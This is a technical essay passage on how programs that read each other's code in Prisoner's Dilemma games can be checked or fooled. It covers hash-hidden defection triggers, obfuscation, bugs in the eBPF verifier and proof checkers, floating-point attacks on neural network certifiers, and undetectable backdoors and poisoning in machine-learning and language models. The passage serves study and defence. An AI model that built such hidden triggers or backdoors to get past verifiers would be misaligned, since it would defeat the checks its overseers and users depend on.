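Real players and gates have finite memory and a deadline, so strictly speaking Rice's theorem does not apply to them. A program with one kilobyte of memory, including whatever it uses to keep its place in the code, can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states. If it runs for more steps than that on some input, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. An analyzer could therefore decide whether the program halts by running it for long enough, but 2⁸¹⁹² has 2,467 digits, and no computer could run that many steps.

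A step limit also makes the all-inputs question decidable, as described earlier. But at a billion inputs per second, trying every 64-bit input takes 585 years, and each additional bit doubles the time.

### The complexity of bounded questions

Complexity theory studies how quickly the computing resources needed to answer a question grow with the question's size. Its simplest model of a program is a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into an output. Suppose a player is a circuit that outputs 1 for "defect". Deciding whether it defects on at least one input is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

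A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is an input on which the player defects. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. 3SAT, the NP-complete problem behind some of the opaque constants described earlier, can be translated into a player that reads its input as values for the variables, defects if they meet every condition in the 3SAT problem, and otherwise cooperates. This player defects on some input exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for checking whether a player can ever defect would therefore give a fast way to solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP, and most researchers believe that no such method exists.

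Programs with a step limit are just as hard to check:

| Question about a program | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does it defect on this input within N steps? | Easy: run it for N steps |
| Does it defect on any input within N steps? | NP-complete |
| Does it ever defect on this input, with m bits of memory and no step limit? | PSPACE-complete, so at least as hard as any problem in NP |
| Does it ever defect on this input, with no limits? | Undecidable |

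(The table measures cost against N and m themselves, not against the number of digits needed to write them.)

An author can prove that a player defects on some input by naming the input, but there may be no proof that short that a player always cooperates. Most researchers believe that NP-complete problems lack short proofs for their "no" answers. If they are right, then in any proof system, some circuits that always cooperate have only extremely long proofs that they do.

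### Hard problems with easy cases

If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. This limit doesn't apply to any single program, because the correct answer for that program is either "yes" or "no", and one of two trivial algorithms prints it. BCF's solver, which helps the eBPF verifier, routinely solves instances of a problem at least as hard as 3SAT.

Sheridan and Sherr raised this objection to obfuscation based on 3SAT. Small changes in how an author generates the problems can greatly change how hard they are to solve. In one experiment they cite, the work needed to solve a problem with n variables grew like 2^(n/17) when there were 4.3 conditions per variable, but only like 2^(n/57) when there were 10. For 570 variables, the first formula gives about 12 billion and the second gives 1,024.

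A problem thought to be hard can also turn out to be easy. An early proposal for opaque predicates was to store a large prime number and test whether a random smaller number divides it. The test always fails, but an analyzer can prove this only by establishing that the stored number is prime. Mathematicians later found a method that always determines quickly whether a number is prime.

A hostile author therefore needs cases that are hard in practice and whose answer the author already knows. Cryptography provides them.

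### A trigger behind a hash

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Computing it takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to go backwards from the 256 bits to a matching text. An author picks a long random text *s*, computes its hash *h*, and submits this program:

```
reading input x:
    if SHA-256(x) = h then return D
    return C
```

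The code contains *h* but not *s*. An outsider can see that the program defects on some input, but can find that input only by guessing. A billion computers, each making a billion guesses per second since the Big Bang, would have had less than one chance in 10⁴¹ of finding it. Tests will show only cooperation, and a solver that looks for triggers would have to reverse the hash. But guessing works if *s* is something predictable, such as the published source code of a well-known player, because the outsider can hash a list of candidates.

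The author can also hide what the program does when the trigger fires by encrypting that part of the code with *s* as the key. Or the author can choose *h* at random instead of starting from a text. If inputs have exactly 256 bits, the chance that some input matches is then about 63%, and even the author doesn't know whether the program can defect.

A sound gate that requires "always cooperates" still refuses the program, even without knowing *s*. After SHA-256 has mixed the bits many times, the analyzer's description of the result typically includes every 256-bit value, and it always includes *h* if some input produces *h*. The analyzer therefore follows both branches, finds that the program may return C or D, and answers "unknown". But the gate can accept a program that compares hashes for an honest purpose, such as checking a password, if both branches have the required property.

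The trigger is also harmless if the reader already knows the only input the program will receive. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, that input is the reader's own source code, so the reader can hash it once and compare the result with *h*. If the two differ, the program will cooperate, but if they match, the program's author has targeted this reader, and the reader defects. Hidden triggers are a problem for gates, such as app stores, that must judge how a program behaves on all inputs. Researchers have planted similar triggers in neural networks.

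### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

The hash hides one input, but the reader can still see the suspicious comparison. A stronger obfuscator would hide everything about how a program works. Ideally, its output would be a virtual black box, meaning anyone with the code could learn only what they could learn by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a 2001 paper, proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The main idea uses two programs that share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*:

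```
First program:   on input x, return b if x = a, otherwise return 0
Second program:  on input P, run program P on a for a limited time;
                 return 1 if the result is b, otherwise return 0
```

Anyone who has both programs, however scrambled, can give the first program's code to the second and get 1. If the first program is replaced with one that always returns 0, the second returns 0. Someone who can only submit inputs to the first program could not notice the replacement without guessing *a*. So the code always reveals something that the outputs do not. Like a player in a program game, the second program takes another program's code as input.

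Many particular secrets can still be safe. As far as anyone knows, the text of the trigger program helps no one find *s*.

### What indistinguishability obfuscation promises

Researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) defines it for circuits. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

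The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is easy to satisfy if running time does not matter, but difficult to satisfy efficiently. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) describes a slow method from the original work on iO. It searches all circuits up to the original's size and outputs the first one, in a fixed order, that computes the same function, so equivalent circuits are replaced by the same circuit.

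iO sounds modest, but it can hide whether a program has a trigger at all. Compare the trigger program, which defects only on *s*, with a harmless program of the same size that always cooperates. They compute different functions, so the definition does not cover them directly. But suppose someone could tell their obfuscated versions apart. That person could find *s* as follows:

1. Pick a number *t* and write a mixed program that behaves like the trigger program on inputs below *t* and like the harmless one on all others.
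2. Obfuscate it. If *s* is below *t*, the mixed program computes the same function as the trigger program, so by iO its obfuscated version looks like the trigger program's. Otherwise it looks like the harmless program's.
3. Use the answer to halve the range in which *s* can lie, and repeat.

With 256-bit inputs, 256 rounds find *s*. Since nobody can find *s* from its hash, nobody can tell the two obfuscated programs apart.

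If a gate uses a sound analyzer, the analyzer never outputs "proved" for the obfuscated trigger program. If a fast analyzer often output "proved" for the obfuscated harmless program, its verdicts would tell the two apart. So any fast, sound analyzer almost always answers "unknown" for the harmless one too. This resembles Rice's theorem, except that the limit is on time rather than computability. Barak and colleagues list such analogues among the possible applications of obfuscators.

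An honest author could still pass the receiver's check without revealing the program, by giving a zero-knowledge proof that the file is an obfuscated version of some program with a valid certificate.

### The assumptions behind iO

Early iO schemes relied on assumptions that their designers had invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of them. Jain and colleagues instead built iO from four assumptions with a longer history. Each says, roughly, that something with a hidden structure looks random:

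- **SXDH:** in certain groups of the kind used in elliptic-curve cryptography, combining two secret exponents gives a result that looks like a random element.
- **Learning with errors (LWE):** linear equations look random once someone has added small errors to the results.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN):** the same is true if the errors are rare but can be large.
- **Simple random generators:** a function can stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

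The proof needs all four to hold even against attackers with much more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the first.

AI models now help look for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the attack lowers the estimated security of one version from 128 bits to at most 108, which cuts the work required by a factor of about a million but leaves the attack impractical. On November 30, Anthropic published new quantum attack methods against two encryption standards whose security rests on relatives of LWE. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that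 three companion papers support the security of such systems. The hardness of LWE remains an assumption, which these results have not refuted.

### What iO costs in practice

Nobody can yet use iO for programs of realistic size. In *Obfuscation* (2026), Vitalik Buterin estimates that the running time of the schemes with the best security proofs exceeds λ¹⁰, where λ is the security level, typically 100 or 120. For λ = 100, that is 10²⁰. He writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that actual runs would outlast the universe.

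*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) is faster but relies on newer assumptions. It replaces one slow stage with matrix multiplications, and the paper estimates that this makes the stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast. The other stages now account for almost all of the computation, and the paper, last revised in June 2026, still calls iO "far from practical".

Early obfuscation experiments used tiny circuits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 bits could take over 6 hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If those are input bits, anyone can learn everything the circuit does by trying all 16 inputs. The 2025 implementation of Diamond iO was incomplete. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (2025), Suegami says that it encrypted only a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, and that its security settings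 might be too optimistic. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits as a goal for the third quarter.

Theory does not require this much overhead. Lu, Mazor and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, proved that if NP problems are hard even for randomized algorithms, an efficient iO scheme must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a circuit of a million gates, ignoring constants, that is about 50,000 extra gates, or 5%. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, cite a scheme whose output grows only slightly faster than the original circuit, but they found even that overhead too large and left their own circuits unobfuscated.

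A third approach, local mixing, does without proofs of security. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes how it adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly replaces small parts with equivalent ones. Trust in it would have to come from surviving attacks, as trust in hash functions did over decades. Local mixing has not yet been tested that way, and many earlier attempts of this kind failed.

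### Which limit binds

A reader that knows its opponent's only input is constrained by the time limit, since with enough steps it can run the opponent. If both players have the same limit of N steps, a cleverer method of prediction does not help in general, because the diagonal opponent *z* needs only slightly more time than the analysis it defeats.

When a reader has to cover every input, whether more time helps depends on the code's author. More time often produces more proofs about honest code, but it is almost useless against a hidden trigger. A reader that tests a billion inputs per second can cover all 29-bit inputs in a second and all 54-bit inputs in a year. The author can cancel the gain from that year by making the secret 25 bits longer, which is about four characters. Here computational complexity limits the reader, at least if the hash function that hides the secret is as hard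 to reverse as it seems.

In practice, a program reading an opponent's code usually runs out of time before undecidability stops it. This time limit is less certain than Rice's theorem, which needs no unproved assumption, because a better algorithm could one day make a particular trigger easy to find.

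## How hostile code can still be wrongly accepted

A hostile author can't get a false "proved" from a sound analyzer as long as the analyzer has no bugs, the property it checks is the right one, the code that runs is the code it analyzed, and the machine executes each instruction the way the analyzer models it. All four assumptions have failed in documented cases.

### Bugs in the eBPF verifier

Some kernel functions return the address of a piece of memory, or 0 if none is available. An eBPF program has to test for 0 before using the address, and until then the verifier is supposed to forbid arithmetic on it. The verifier enforced this ban only for address types on a list. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type, and nobody added it to the list.

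*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier mishandled addresses that might be 0. A program could copy such an address, add 1 to the copy, and then test whether the original was 0. If it was, the verifier treated the copy as 0 too, although it was 1. Attackers could use this mismatch to read and write kernel memory.

Like CUPOD, this check was permissive by default and allowed arithmetic on every type not on the list. If it had instead used a list of allowed types, forgetting the new type would only have caused false refusals.

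Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025, 520 of them in the verifier. Not all of the verifier flaws let unsafe programs through. Most of the cases came from the kernel's record of fixes and only 7% from the public vulnerability database, so counts of published vulnerabilities miss most flaws.

False acceptances are hard to find by testing because usually nothing visible happens when the verifier accepts a program it should refuse (*Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle*, a 2025 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference). To expose such errors, Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, ran accepted programs, recorded the values that occurred, and added checks that these values fell within the verifier's own descriptions of possible values. In one month they found 15 previously unknown bugs, two of which could give an attacker higher privileges.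 Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, compared the verifier's verdicts with a written specification and found 13 more bugs, including some that caused false refusals.

Other researchers try to prove parts of the verifier correct. Agni, a tool from Rutgers University, translates the verifier's C code for arithmetic into logical formulas and uses a solver to check that the values the verifier tracks include every value the program could produce. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) reports that Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions. Linux developers now run Agni in their routine tests, and Vishwanathan and colleagues report that the arithmetic and jump operations have passed its checks up to a test version of Linux 7.1. Linux 6.18 adopted a new method for multiplying bit patterns, which *Improved Tristate Multiplication With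 Formalization in Rocq* (2026) supports with machine-checked proofs.

These proofs cover only a small part of the verifier. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the verifier more than doubled in size in four years and has no formal specification, so for most of it nobody has written down what a proof would have to show.

### Bugs in a small proof checker

A small checker is easier to get right, but it can still have serious bugs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in the 5,000-line proof checker of BCF, the certificate system proposed for Linux.

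One bug was in a rule for comparing two products, y · a and x · a. For ordinary integers, if a is positive, the products are in the same order as y and x. But computers store integers in a fixed number of bits, so a product can wrap around. A signed 8-bit integer can hold only −128 to 127, so 64 · 2 becomes −128, which is less than 0 · 2 even though 64 is greater than 0. The rule did not exclude such cases, so it could prove a false statement.

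A single false statement is enough to prove anything. Cai and colleagues used such a statement in a forged 13-step certificate, which the checker accepted as proof of whatever condition the kernel required. For some other kinds of step, the checker accepted any equation without checking it. Such steps made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's test proofs, so honest use had not exposed the problem.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that the checker accepts only valid certificates, and another that its C code follows the specification. Keel rejects the forgeries. On 1,588 real program files, it gave the same verdicts as the old checker and was 1.3 times as fast. Cai and colleagues used AI tools to help write the proof about the C code, which alone takes more than 52,000 lines. They still have to trust the C compiler and the part of the eBPF verifier that generates the conditions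 to be proved.

### When the machine differs from the model

The eBPF verifier checks bytecode, but the processor runs machine code that a second compiler inside the kernel produces from it. Chen and colleagues attribute 222 of the flaws they studied to this compiler. *bpf, s390* (Kim, July 2026) reported a mismatch between the verifier and the compiler on one processor architecture. After a change to the verifier, the compiler could fail to clear old data from half of a register. An ordinary user could exploit this to take full control of the machine if its administrator allowed ordinary users to load eBPF programs. The verifier change first appeared in Linux 6.18, which also adopted the proven multiplication.

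Arithmetic itself can also differ from the model. Mathematicians reason about real numbers, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Consider this player:

```
reading input x:
    y := (x + 100000000) - 100000000
    if y = x then return C else return D
```

With real numbers, y always equals x, so an analyzer that reasons in real arithmetic can prove that the player always cooperates. But a 32-bit floating-point number can't represent 100,000,001. If x is 1, the sum rounds to 100,000,000, y becomes 0, and the player defects.

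Researchers have used such errors to attack neural network verifiers, which try to prove that a network is robust, for example that it still recognizes an image after any change smaller than a given size. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to search efficiently for inputs that disprove a verifier's claims, and how to construct networks that lead another verifier to wrong results. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents networks whose real robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

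Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this depends on a hostile author. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes to an image of at most about two millionths, and none at the sizes normally used in tests.

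Murray then altered the networks using the same trick as the player above. One layer adds a large constant, and the next subtracts its effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The altered networks were nearly as accurate as before, and some of their certificates were now false:

| Images | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
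|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small color photos (CIFAR-10) | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

The defense is to include rounding in the proof. The original certifier checks that the network's top-scoring answer leads the others by too much for any allowed change to the image to overturn it. Murray's version also calculates how far rounding could shift the outputs for any such image, and requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. The stricter check rejected few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where more precise measurements before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most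 of the networks.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python, so it could still have bugs of the first kind.

### When the proof is about the wrong property

A proof that a program returns C covers only the return value. Suppose C means "I have paid you". The program could call a bank's payment service, return C, and cancel the payment a minute later. Even if it never cancels, the proof doesn't show that the bank carries out the payment. In a repeated game, a proof about the first move doesn't cover the second.

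*Heimdall* (2026), which describes a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust, lists nine classes of bugs in programs that the eBPF verifier accepts. The tool found nine such bugs in real software, and developers have confirmed and fixed eight. In one class, a monitoring program reserves a fixed amount of memory for text, fills only part of it, and then sends all of it to the user. The unfilled part can contain leftover kernel data, including what look like memory addresses. The verifier normally stops programs from reading memory they haven't filled, but it makes an exception for privileged monitoring programs. It still checks that the memory is accessible, but not whether its contents should leave the kernel.

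These were honest mistakes, but a hostile author can look for such gaps, and *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) explains why some are likely to exist. The verifier is essentially a list of forbidden behaviors, so it permits any harmful behavior its designers didn't think of. For example, early versions had no rule about how programs must align data on the stack, and attackers could use that omission to disrupt the machine.

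Hostile code can also exploit the functions it calls. Two thirds of the flaws that Chen and colleagues collected were in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions and storage that eBPF programs use. The verifier can prove that a program calls a function correctly, but if the function has a bug, the program can still do damage.

More proof effort doesn't fix a wrong specification. People have to compare the specification with what they want, and the host can limit the damage by restricting what a program can access, as WebAssembly does. This problem doesn't arise in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs depend only on the two moves.

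### When different code runs

Even a perfect proof about the program an opponent shows is useless if the opponent runs a different one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how this can happen without any trace in the source code.

Thompson modified a C compiler to recognize the Unix login program and add a secret password to it. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.

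To hide it, Thompson used the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing version of the compiler has to compile each new one. The attack has three steps:

1. Add a second modification, which recognizes the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both modifications during compilation. It can do this because a program can contain a description of its own text, as in Howard's MIRROR.
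2. Compile this altered source code and install the result as the official compiler.
3. Remove both modifications from the source code.

From then on, when anyone compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both modifications again. A reader who checks the source of the login program and the compiler finds nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects against this, and that the same attack could work at lower levels, such as in a processor's microcode.

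The first of three partial defenses is the reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, bit for bit. Developers have to remove anything that would vary, such as the date of compilation. Several people can then compile the program independently and compare their files with the published one. This detects changes the publisher made after compilation, but not Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted file.

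David A. Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, can detect Thompson's attack by using a second, independent compiler. This compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source code again. If the source code accurately represents the suspect compiler and the build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. If the two files differ, the suspect compiler may contain something that its source code doesn't. The method fails if both original compilers contain the same hidden modification.

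The third defense, remote attestation, is for programs that run on someone else's computer. The reader sends a fresh random number, and a security chip in that computer signs it together with a hash of the software the computer loaded. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a reproducible build. The random number prevents the computer's owner from replaying an old answer. The reader has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key. A hash taken at startup also doesn't cover later changes, such as the attacker's change to a stored setting in the theft from the trading bot JaredFromSubway.

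Program games avoid all this by definition, because each submitted program is the one that runs, as if a trusted referee executed it. The results on cooperation depend on this rule. Without it, a player could show DUPOC's source code and run DefectBot. That would be an undetectable deviation in the sense of Duclaux and colleagues, so if both players could do it, their result would again leave only mutual defection.

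### Running the analyzer out of time

A hostile author can also submit code that takes too long to analyze. This can't cause a false acceptance if the gate refuses by default, because the analyzer outputs "proved" only after it finishes. For example, Linux refuses a program that reaches the eBPF verifier's instruction limit.

The default has to cover every way an analysis can end early. If a gate accepts a program whenever the analyzer raises no alarm, an author can get code accepted by crashing the analyzer. An analyzer that examines only the first part of a large file must not output "proved" for the whole file.

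Without limits on time and memory, a hostile author could keep the analyzer so busy that it never gets to anyone else's code. Keel therefore limits both in proportion to the size of the input, and rejects the certificate when either limit is reached. Cai and colleagues proved that the checker always stays within these limits. None of the 1,891 certificates in their tests reached a limit, and tracking time and memory use added about 2% to the checking time for the largest ones.

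A player in a program game has to stop its own search early enough to return D before the game's deadline. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the game's rules. In Fortnow's version, a program that never stops gets 0, so an opponent that could keep DUPOC analyzing forever would leave it worse off than mutual defection would.

### How many attempts the author gets

Refusing code by default doesn't protect against the other failures, because in each of them the reader has what looks like a valid proof. How dangerous they are depends largely on how often the hostile author can try again.

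An attacker can privately test programs against the eBPF verifier for months and needs only one that works. The verifier is large, its source code is public, and new versions can introduce bugs, as Linux 6.18 did. AI makes the search easier, and Kim used it to find and analyze the July 2026 bug. Linux's main protection is therefore that ordinary users can't load eBPF programs by default. SafeBPF adds another by using hardware to limit which memory a program can reach, so a verifier bug alone is not enough for an attack to succeed.

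A proof checker can stay small even when the proofs become more powerful. Cai and colleagues stored Keel's rewriting rules in a table, separate from the code that applies them. They added 13 rules by writing 633 lines of proof, without changing any of the C functions. Each rule needs its own proof before it enters the table, so if the few remaining trusted parts are correct, a new rule doesn't give a hostile author a new mistake to exploit.

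This matters even more for a player in a program game than for Linux, which can be patched after the first attack, because a player can't change its program after submitting it. If its checker is well known, an opponent may have found a bug in advance and can submit a defector with a forged proof of cooperation. The player is better off with a small checker that has itself been proved correct than with a large one that can prove more programs cooperative. A missed proof loses at most 2 points in one match, while a bug in a popular checker lets the same forgery work against everyone who uses it.

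## When the opponent or the reader is a neural network

Much of what today's AI agents do depends on trained weights, not on code a programmer wrote. A neural network's code is short and mostly multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, repeating this for each layer. The weights, often billions of numbers, determine what the network does with an input. Duclaux and colleagues include model weights among the things a player could submit in a program game.

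Some of the earlier methods still work. A player can check whether two files of weights are identical. One pass through a standard network always finishes because it takes a fixed number of steps, so a reader with the weights, the input and any random numbers it uses can run the network to find out its move. Proofs are much harder to get. In the proof system described earlier, a sentence about a program has to include an encoding of that program, so DUPOC(k) would need a k of at least 7 billion to prove anything about a network with 7 billion weights.

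### Bounding the output of a network

Neural network verifiers try to determine whether a property holds for every input, usually within a limited range. Like analyzers of ordinary programs, they use over-approximation.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with 0. Take a player with two such neurons, whose input x is a number between −1 and 1:

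```
a := max(0, x)
b := max(0, -x)
if a + b > 1.5 then return D else return C
```

Interval analysis finds that a and b each lie in [0, 1], so a + b lies in [0, 2], and the analysis can't rule out that the player defects. In fact, a and b are never both positive, so a + b is never more than 1. Interval analysis misses this because it bounds each variable separately.

Better verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1, which proves that the player always cooperates.

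In a larger network, these bounds can still be too loose. The verifier then picks a neuron whose sum can be positive or negative and analyzes each case separately. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter, but splitting n neurons this way can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-hard, which is why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

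A hostile author can increase the number of cases the verifier must check without changing what the network computes. Suppose a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the verifier never has to split it. The author can replace the neuron's output with 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z), which always equals z but contains two neurons that may need splitting. The tool Relusplitter rewrites networks in a similar way to make test problems harder.

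### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on shared problems in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Property | Solved |
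|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows given rules over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 of 200 |

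The last row matters most for language models, because they are transformers too. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operations, which are harder to bound than a simple neuron. These problems use networks that had already been shrunk to two or three layers. They also leave out images that a basic method could handle, so the 123 solved problems were among the harder ones.

The two best tools solved all 120 problems in the set that included Relusplitter's rewritten networks, while PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 78%. The competition also included networks that encode 3SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of those.

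The tools are not equally reliable. The organizers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, although this count includes missing counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, but it had ten incorrect results on other problems. The vision transformer problems included almost no images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require a checkable proof with each "property holds" result. As described earlier, even a correct proof about real numbers may not hold for the actual network because of rounding errors.

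Language models are much larger. Even the relatively small ones in a study discussed below have 7 to 9 billion weights, at least 50 times as many as VGG-16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, predicts the same next token (a word or part of one) under small changes to its input. The method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the false certificates in the tests, but lowered the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% for one size of input change. A factor chosen by testing does not make the method sound, and a hostile author could look for a case that the tests missed.

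The property is also very different from "always cooperates". An opponent's source code can differ from the expected text by whole words, not just by tiny numerical changes. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may have to try every possible text. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

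*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest trainer can hide in a classifier. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

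One construction uses digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. The backdoored classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. Someone who lacks the signing key and can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make new ones. But this guarantee does not cover readers who can inspect the weights, and they might notice the signature check.

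Another construction is undetectable even to a reader who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The tampered numbers look random but have a hidden pattern along a secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction changes the classifier's answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of the neurons described above. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems related to learning with errors (LWE) are hard. The proof for single-layer networks assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points that someone has planted in a random network of connections. Nobody has proved the same for modern language models.

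Such backdoors also limit verifiers, for the same reason as the obfuscated triggers described earlier. Suppose a training method normally produces networks whose answers stay the same when the input changes slightly, and someone finds an undetectable backdoor for it. A fast, sound verifier must then almost always answer "unknown" even for the clean networks, or its verdicts would reveal the backdoored ones.

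Like other hidden triggers, these backdoors mainly threaten gates that must approve a network for all inputs. A gate could itself supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this takes substantial resources and works only if the client already knows which training method to use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

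*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, using only the model's answers. Its methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for one input can be computed from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs.

For example, suppose the correct answers follow a function f with f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x. If the range of inputs makes x + r completely random, whoever prepared x to trigger the backdoor has no control over the inputs the model receives.

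This requires the correct answers to have a known structure. It can protect someone who uses an untrusted network as a tool, but it does not help against an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only correct answer is the move the opponent's program actually makes.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can plant a backdoor in a language model only through the labels of training examples. The labels mark which inputs should trigger the bad behavior, so if training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with access to the model and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

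Kaneko tested this on four language models with two kinds of secret trigger. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When learning the trigger required solving a problem related to LWE, both stayed at chance.

The result doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or tamper with the training randomness, and the author of an opposing player can do both. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which a player in a single game doesn't have.

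### Networks that respond to each other's parameters

Program games usually treat a player's code as fixed text. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, t Napel and Müller instead let each player choose a list of numbers, like a network's weights. A fixed formula computes each player's probability of cooperating from both players' numbers, so a player who changes their own numbers also changes the opponent's probability.

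They derive an exact threshold at which selfish learning shifts from defection toward cooperation. A simple case with the usual payoffs shows why this threshold exists. Suppose both players start alike and adjust their numbers in small steps to raise their own payoffs. When an adjustment raises a player's own probability of cooperating by a small amount, it raises the opponent's by r times that amount.

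- **If both always defect,** cooperating slightly more costs a player 1 point per unit of probability, while the opponent's response is worth 4r. Cooperation begins to grow if r is more than 1/4.
- **If both always cooperate,** the cost is 2 points and the response is worth 3r. Full cooperation lasts only if r is more than 2/3.

If r is 1/2, both players cooperate two thirds of the time. The formula fixes r here, so the players cannot choose it. A hostile author who could choose would prefer a network that ignores the opponent and defects.

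### Language models that read and write players

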